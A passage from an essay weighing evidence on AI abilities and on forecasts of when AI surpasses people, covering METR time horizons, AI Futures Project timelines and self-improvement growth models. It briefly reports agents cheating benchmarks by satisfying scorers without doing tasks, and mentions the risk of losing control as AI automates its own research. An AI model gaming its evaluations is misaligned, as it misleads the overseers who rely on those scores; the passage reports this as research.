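djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave. The method was to rank open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, and then to check which had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had fallen in the previous six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when mathematicians resolved fewer than one a year on average and four in their best year.

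Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had achieved over the past decade. This does not support the idea that AI is mostly good at hunting for counterexamples, where a single lucky find settles the problem.

The count is a limited measure of AI against mathematicians. It includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, so it compares mathematicians who had AI with mathematicians who didn't. It also leaves out everything mathematicians find easy, because a question that somebody settles in a week never becomes a famous open problem. Any success by AI on a list of problems that people have failed to solve looks superhuman. The count also doesn't measure other parts of mathematics, such as deciding what to ask and building theories that others can use.

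The result also depends on which problems are counted. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, which language models judge by comparing them in pairs, and warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus. OpenAI's October release resolved 90 of those 500, or 18%. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems, is much less selective. It reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, many concerned minor questions about number sequences, and some agents had proved the wrong thing because the question contained a mistake.

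The top-100 count is still impressive. These are the problems mathematicians write about most, and a change from under one a year to 32 in six months is far too large to be explained by the choice of list. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, predicted then that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, other mathematicians at the same congress said that AI had helped them only in limited ways. They spoke before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and Tsimerman's prediction has held up better. AI with a few human partners now outperforms the rest of the profession at settling well-defined open questions.

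### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts let us compare AI with an institution. The US National Hurricane Center publishes an official forecast of each storm's path, which can be checked against the actual path a few days later. Its forecasters have used AI models since June 2025. The best known is Google DeepMind's. The news agency AFP reported in November 2026 that this model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared it with the official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. He found that it predicted the storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and their strength about as well.

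Experts make official forecasts by weighing many computer models, including DeepMind's, along with readings from aircraft and satellites. They could see the AI's predicted path, yet their forecasts were on average less accurate than if they had copied it. In this case AI clearly beat a group of experts with all their tools, though the comparison covers only part of one season.

The model still depends on people for its starting observations. It also does only part of the center's job, since forecasters still decide when to issue warnings. Outperforming one institution at one task is much less than outperforming all people together, which would include running hospitals, building particle detectors and negotiating treaties. AI contributes to all of these, but as a tool inside organisations that people run, so it is not "smarter than all of humanity" in the strongest sense.

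### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, has 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers developed them from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the same question.

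An accuracy of 97% is excellent for a single question but may not be for a long job. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent and go unnoticed, it will complete a twenty-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). Real agents catch many of their own errors, which is why they can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People make careless mistakes too, but a person who can solve a simple problem can usually solve it again when a detail changes. The models do this less reliably than their single-try scores suggest.

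Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text, presumably because a model that has misread a picture reasons from the wrong facts. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Because they selected questions that some model had answered wrongly, their test exaggerates how often models make mistakes in everyday use. It still disproves the claim that AI is better than people at every mental task.

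### Physical work

Robots are further behind. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, research teams wrote software to guide a simulated household robot through fifty chores, such as tidying a room or preparing food. The organisers supplied 10,000 recordings of people doing the chores by steering the same robot. The winning software scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. The robot's body can't be the reason for the low score, because people had managed the chores with it.

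Real robots are also limited by their bodies. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid home robot. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it, a human operator in a headset was controlling it, and it still took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. A superhuman intelligence controlling the same hands might not have been much faster. Both examples are about a year old, and the gap has probably narrowed since.

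AI does much better at physical work that needs no hands, such as driving. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads. The researchers work for Waymo, but the difference is large. An AI driver only has to steer, accelerate and brake, whereas a plumber has to feel whether a joint is tight.

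### Why one date is misleading

AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the result. A developer can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times, score every attempt automatically and adjust the parameters towards what worked. Proofs, programs and games all allow this. Weather forecasts can be checked in a similar way, against the recorded paths of past storms. But nobody can score a thousand attempts at planning the same wedding, and a robot that learns by trial and error in a real kitchen learns slowly and damages things.

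Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, concluded from the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* proposes a similar scale, from purely deductive fields such as mathematics to those where only an experiment can decide between theories. Its physics example is an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without finding a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is weak evidence of a gap between AI and people, because physicists have also failed to solve this problem for generations. Neither account explains the visual mistakes very well, since a computer can also check answers to questions about pictures.

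Skill in one field is therefore a poor guide to skill in another. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. A model can even improve in one ability while getting worse in another. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, yet thezvi, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. The best hurricane forecaster is a specialised model that can't prove theorems. When people say that "AI" has surpassed humans in several fields, they are often combining the achievements of different systems.

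Any single date for AI surpassing people depends on how the forecaster combines these fields. If one demanding field is enough, it happened in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. If AI has to surpass people in every field, it could be decades away, and the last field could be plumbing or nursing. Dates in between depend on how much weight the forecaster gives each field, and Musk doesn't specify any weights in his forecasts.

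An overall date is also a poor guide to the few abilities that would matter in a conflict. Mathematics didn't seem to be one of them until recently. In October 2026 the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI had just released, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but the government and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new encryption, as thezvi reports. AI may already be able to help break codes that protect banks and governments, even though it cannot reliably load a dishwasher. Its physical clumsiness would matter in a conflict too, because AI still needs people to build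 and repair the machines it runs on.

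## How forecasts of AI ability are made

Many forecasters predict when AI will reach a given ability by extrapolating its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which is usually much longer than the AI takes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in March 2025. Other forecasters extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, or ask panels of experts. Forecasts of when AI will match leading professionals range from 2027 to 2050. People who want to resist have a year or two before AI overtakes the best of them if the early dates are right, and more than twenty years if the late ones are.

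### Measuring AI in human hours

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours.
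2. METR gives an AI agent the same tasks and runs it six times on each.
3. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

METR fits the curve to the logarithm of the task's length. Without the logarithm, it looks like this:

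P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

- t is the length of the task for a human expert.
- P(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.
- k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/k).

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), which implies a k of about 0.81. With that k, the curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Extended to 99% reliability, it gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

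An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

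### Extending the trend

On METR's original set of 170 tasks, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, which METR rounds to seven months. In early 2026 METR released version 1.1, which has 228 tasks and raises the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizon doubled every 131 days (4.3 months) from 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set over the same period. Counting only models since 2024, it doubled every 89 days.

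Some of this acceleration comes from the change in tasks. Although the models themselves hadn't changed, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for old models and raising them for recent ones makes the trend steeper.

In March 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* adds that even the 16-hour measurement was noisy. If 16 hours is still used as the starting point, reaching a longer task takes log₂(length in hours ÷ 16) doublings, which is 3.4 for a work month of 167 hours and 7.0 for a work year of 2,000 hours.

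| Doubling time | Models used to estimate it | 50% horizon reaches a work month | 50% horizon reaches a work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | January 2028 | December 2029 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 89 days | since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |

These dates are for a 50% chance of success. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays as wide as GPT-5's, the dates for an 80% chance are about eleven months later at the 131-day rate.

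A forecast's starting point could also be badly wrong. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every 131 days.

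Extrapolation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR compared a constant doubling time with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that constant doubling fitted the data on models up to March 2025 much better. Some forecasters nevertheless expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, partly because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one. If the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a work year in January 2028 instead of September 2028. It becomes infinite in October 2029, because all the doublings together, though infinite in number, take only ten times as long as the first. An infinite horizon would mean that the AI could do a task of any length at least half the time. Nobody can tell from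 the existing data whether doubling times are shrinking by 10%, by 2% or not at all.

### What the tasks leave out

METR itself lists most of the reasons for caution. Its tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The people who did the tasks were also new to the material. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a freelancer or new employee. Someone who knows the project might finish the same work much sooner.

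METR rated its tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses, and METR acknowledges, that the tasks also involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with and that few of them penalize mistakes. A conflict between AI and people would be messy, full of opponents and very unforgiving of mistakes, so a long time horizon on METR's tasks is weak evidence that an AI would win one.

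On the benchmark, AI has steadily progressed from programming tasks that take a skilled programmer seconds to ones that take hours. This shows that AI has become far more useful for programming, which is also how people build better AI. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark shows "almost nothing" about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers.

His complaint that METR timed too few people is harder to dismiss. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 131 days,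 that would shift the dates in the table by about five months either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, a possible bias that remains untested.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed this easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024, which probably made progress look faster than it was. The easy stretch can't explain later growth, which was all beyond it. The horizon doubled three times in eleven months, from about two hours for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to Mythos Preview's in March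 2026.

Agents sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, has several people review the suspicious ones, and has rewritten or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. Any cheating run that METR misses counts as a success and makes the estimated time horizon too long.

The best check is how agents do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed actual research tasks alone. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough fit of METR's curve to these numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon doubled every five months, which is between METR's two main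 rates, but both horizons are about twenty times shorter than METR's figures would suggest.

The same fit gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. This is a rough calculation from two points a month, but it agrees with Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Agents at OpenAI are evidently completing some longer research tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, which matters a lot to an employer who has to check every result.

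Researchers have not agreed on how far AI performance on real work lags behind the benchmark. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with horizons on METR's tasks, horizons are only two or three times shorter on ordinary tasks inside AI companies and about twenty times longer on software tasks whose results are very easy to check. With METR's figure at 16 hours, the same model could have a horizon of about six hours or two months of work, depending on the task.

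In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Judging arguments and choosing what to test are central to research, so these results are evidence against extending the programming trend to research as a whole.

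### Forecasting from the speed of programmers

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group relied heavily on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him.

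In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, switched to a method they prefer, based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. They forecast when AI companies will reach the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

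U(t) − 1 = (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t ÷ d)

Here U₀ is the uplift now, d is the doubling time and U(t) is the uplift after t months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. This takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

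The inputs to this arithmetic are guesses. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. The doubling time comes largely from the same kind of survey, in which the uplift employees reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. From those answers, the forecasters get a doubling time of about 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The table changes one input at a time.

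| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The predicted date depends surprisingly little on the uplift required. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the value in the group's more detailed model, delays the date by less than four months. This is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, where the required horizon could be one year, three years or anything else. The date depends far more on the present uplift, which people who work with these tools every day estimate at anywhere from almost nothing to fourfold.

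The group also extrapolated time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

Their final forecasts differed more than their methods. Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland traced the gap between himself and Kokotajlo partly to the values they had chosen for the model's inputs. He guessed that the biggest factor outside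 the model was a "pure vibes-level difference" in how they extrapolate progress in coding agents. The forecasts therefore depend more on personal judgment than their precision suggests.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The group's later milestones are each more demanding than the Automated Coder:

- The Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
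- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In plain words, this is expert-level AI.
- Superintelligence has its usual meaning in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), with the best humans as the standard.

With Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model takes about a year to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Changing only the rate at which AI improves at choosing good research directions to Lifland's value lengthens this to 1.75 years. Adding these gaps to their August medians for the Automated Coder puts superintelligence around the end of 2028 for Kokotajlo and late 2031 for Lifland. These dates are approximate because medians don't add exactly.

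In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028. Lifland's median for its arrival moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group's main reason for predicting earlier dates was METR's estimate, five days before, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had been, mostly because of AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November.

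Forecasters should revise their forecasts after surprising evidence, but if one report can move a median by three years, the next could move it back. Outsiders also can't check this report properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He worried that some people were treating full superintelligence that year as expected rather than just possible.

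The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors call for an international agreement to slow AI down. Citing their dates as evidence that resistance will fail would be circular, because the forecasts leave resistance out.

### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* made enough concrete predictions for its authors to grade it. In early 2026 they judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and in August they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

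The 65% grade averages very different things. A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had pulled the average up. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Uplift is the more relevant indicator, because it drives the leap to superintelligence in the scenario.

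The authors marked some of their own predictions as wrong. The scenario had China merging its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, but this had not happened by August. Leading American labs had not secured themselves against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The largest numerical error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI, which did not increase in the survey they had chosen.

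Then in November they concluded from METR's estimate that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, uplift had gone from the scenario's worst-performing technical prediction to ahead of schedule. AI improved a great deal in that time, but part of the change came from replacing their own guess about uplift with METR's estimate. *AI 2027* has clearly done better than most equally ambitious forecasts. Its most important prediction, that AI research will advance faster than its human researchers can follow, can't be graded yet because it concerns the future.

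### Asking people what they expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel instead of extrapolating a trend. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In April and May 2026, both groups estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming AI reaches that level this century.

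This is about twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's dates for a similar milestone. The gap would be larger if the question did not assume that the milestone will be reached by 2100. Almost all of the panel's answers predate the first of 2026's famous mathematical results, and all predate METR's report on Anthropic. Some panellists would surely give earlier dates today, though probably not two decades earlier.

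In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed its own staff and the American public about AI's current and future abilities. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published that October, reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

Anthropic's staff can see models that the public can't, but people who expect little from AI seldom work there, and the staff profit if AI succeeds. Their forecast has held up so far. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a month after the forecast was published, and many mathematicians would consider it worthy of a Nobel Prize if mathematics had one. A sceptic could object that a mathematician supplied the starting idea.

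### Why the dates differ so much

Some of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. An AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by excelling once in a single field, but the Forecasting Research Institute's question requires it to beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, including those where AI improves slowest. A person could consistently expect the discovery in 2028 and expect AI to beat professionals in the last of those occupations in 2050.

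Small changes in the wording of a survey question can move a forecast by decades, even when the logic barely changes. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, let alone 69 years later. A survey's date for "human-level AI" is therefore incomplete without the question that was asked.

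People also disagree about how far to trust a trend. Anthropic's survey is good evidence of this, because its two groups had similar views of present AI but very different expectations for 2030. The AI Futures Project extends exponential curves and expects them to steepen once AI speeds up research. Sceptics expect progress to slow on work that a computer can't score, and it already seems to be slowing at OpenAI for anyone who needs 80% reliability. Both expectations fit the record so far. Time horizons have grown exponentially for seven years, and AI has repeatedly been less useful in practice than its benchmark scores implied.

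Deployment adds another delay. A company can have an AI capable of doing a job long before putting it to work, because the company first has to connect the AI to its systems, satisfy its lawyers and find out when the AI fails. thezvi lists several events that people confuse when they discuss timelines, including the first system with some ability, its first large effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. An AI in a data centre that did research at a superhuman level would be an example of the first event. How soon the others followed would depend partly on what people let it do.

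### Comparisons with individuals

None of these forecasts compares AI with all of humanity.

| Milestone | Human standard | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of a work year | one skilled person new to the task | September 2028 or December 2029 | METR's trends, extended |
| Automated Coder | one company's software engineers | medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Lifland and colleagues, August |
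| Superhuman AI Researcher | a team of the best AI researchers | probably 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November |
| Expert-level AI | the top experts in each kind of cognitive task | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November |
| Superiority in every non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professionals | 2047 or 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Nobel-level discovery | an outstanding scientist | by 2030, according to 91% of staff and 39% of the public | Anthropic |

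The Superhuman AI Researcher comes closest to a comparison with all of humanity, since it has to replace a whole team, but only in one field and only against people without AI. Even the AI Futures Project's superintelligence has to beat only the best individuals. To forecast AI that surpasses humanity as a whole, a forecaster would also have to estimate how many copies could run, how well they would work together, and how much people could achieve with AI tools. METR's tasks provide no data on any of these.

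Outperforming all people together is harder than outperforming the professionals in each occupation, so a panellist who expects AI to outperform those professionals only around 2050 must think Musk's date of about 2031 is almost twenty years too early. The AI Futures Project's dates support Musk less strongly than the panellist's date contradicts him. Expert-level AI in 2027 would make his forecast much more believable, but it could exist for years before it outperformed everyone combined.

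## Whether AI research can speed itself up

If AI matches the top human experts in 2027, it might take another ten years to surpass humanity as a whole, or only one. How long it takes depends mainly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Elections, court cases and treaty talks don't speed up when AI progress does, so if ten years of progress happens in one, people have a tenth of the time to react.

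People might also understand less of what was happening. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that a company gains a large advantage by automating its research before its rivals do, which gives companies a strong incentive to take people out of the process. Anthropic itself warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

A feedback loop can fade away instead of growing into what Good called an explosion. A microphone near its loudspeaker howls only if the sound comes back louder each time.

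### A simple growth model

Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Let S be software quality, meaning how much useful work those chips can do, and let C be all the research effort so far. Both start at 1. A simple form of a model that economists use for research connects them like this:

S = C^r

Here r is the return on research effort, the number of times software quality doubles when total effort doubles. Doubling the effort makes software four times as good if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

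Each doubling of software quality requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the AI doing the work is twice as productive, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times the effort and 0.71 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, it takes four times the effort and twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

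| Return on effort (r) | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 years | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 1.7 years |

Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. For any r above 1, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 20 months when r is 2. No real process can do that, so r must eventually fall or something else must run short.

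Nobody knows r for frontier AI. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated it for several kinds of software in 2024 and got about 0.8 for a leading chess program and more than 1 for some others, with wide margins of error. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central value of 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes every value of r in the table.

### Experiments need chips

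The model leaves out something every AI company complains about. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and this takes compute that extra researchers don't bring with them. A common way to include it is:

Research output = L^a × E^(1 − a)

L is research labour, whether human or AI, E is the compute available for experiments, and a is the importance of labour relative to compute. If labour and compute matter equally, a is one half, and ten times the labour with the same compute produces only about 3.2 (√10) times as much research.

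This weakens the loop considerably. With a fixed supply of chips, progress speeds up only if r is above 1/a, which is 2 when a is one half. At Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before, instead of taking 11% less time.

The real effect is probably smaller, because companies keep buying chips and better software lets them run the same experiment on fewer chips. It could also be larger, because the formula assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this assumption in 2025 with data from four AI companies. Labour replaced compute easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If the second version is right, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting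 for chips.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence about a real company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

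The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

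The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

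METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

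People can also double the pace of AI progress by finding a better technique, without AI doing the research. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. However, they are unlikely to explain all of METR's result, because the first ones came out a year before October 2025.

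### Help rather than autonomy

People still direct the research at Anthropic. One of them told METR that they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life", or early hints that it soon might.

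Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Staff answered with emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR gave the result little weight.

A large number is nevertheless what the growth model predicts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from a doubled pace. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Her reasoning has three steps:

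1. AI improves through better software and through more training compute. If each used to provide half the progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total without extra compute. If software used to provide two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
2. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
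3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months, Cotra suggests, the uplift may have to be about 10.

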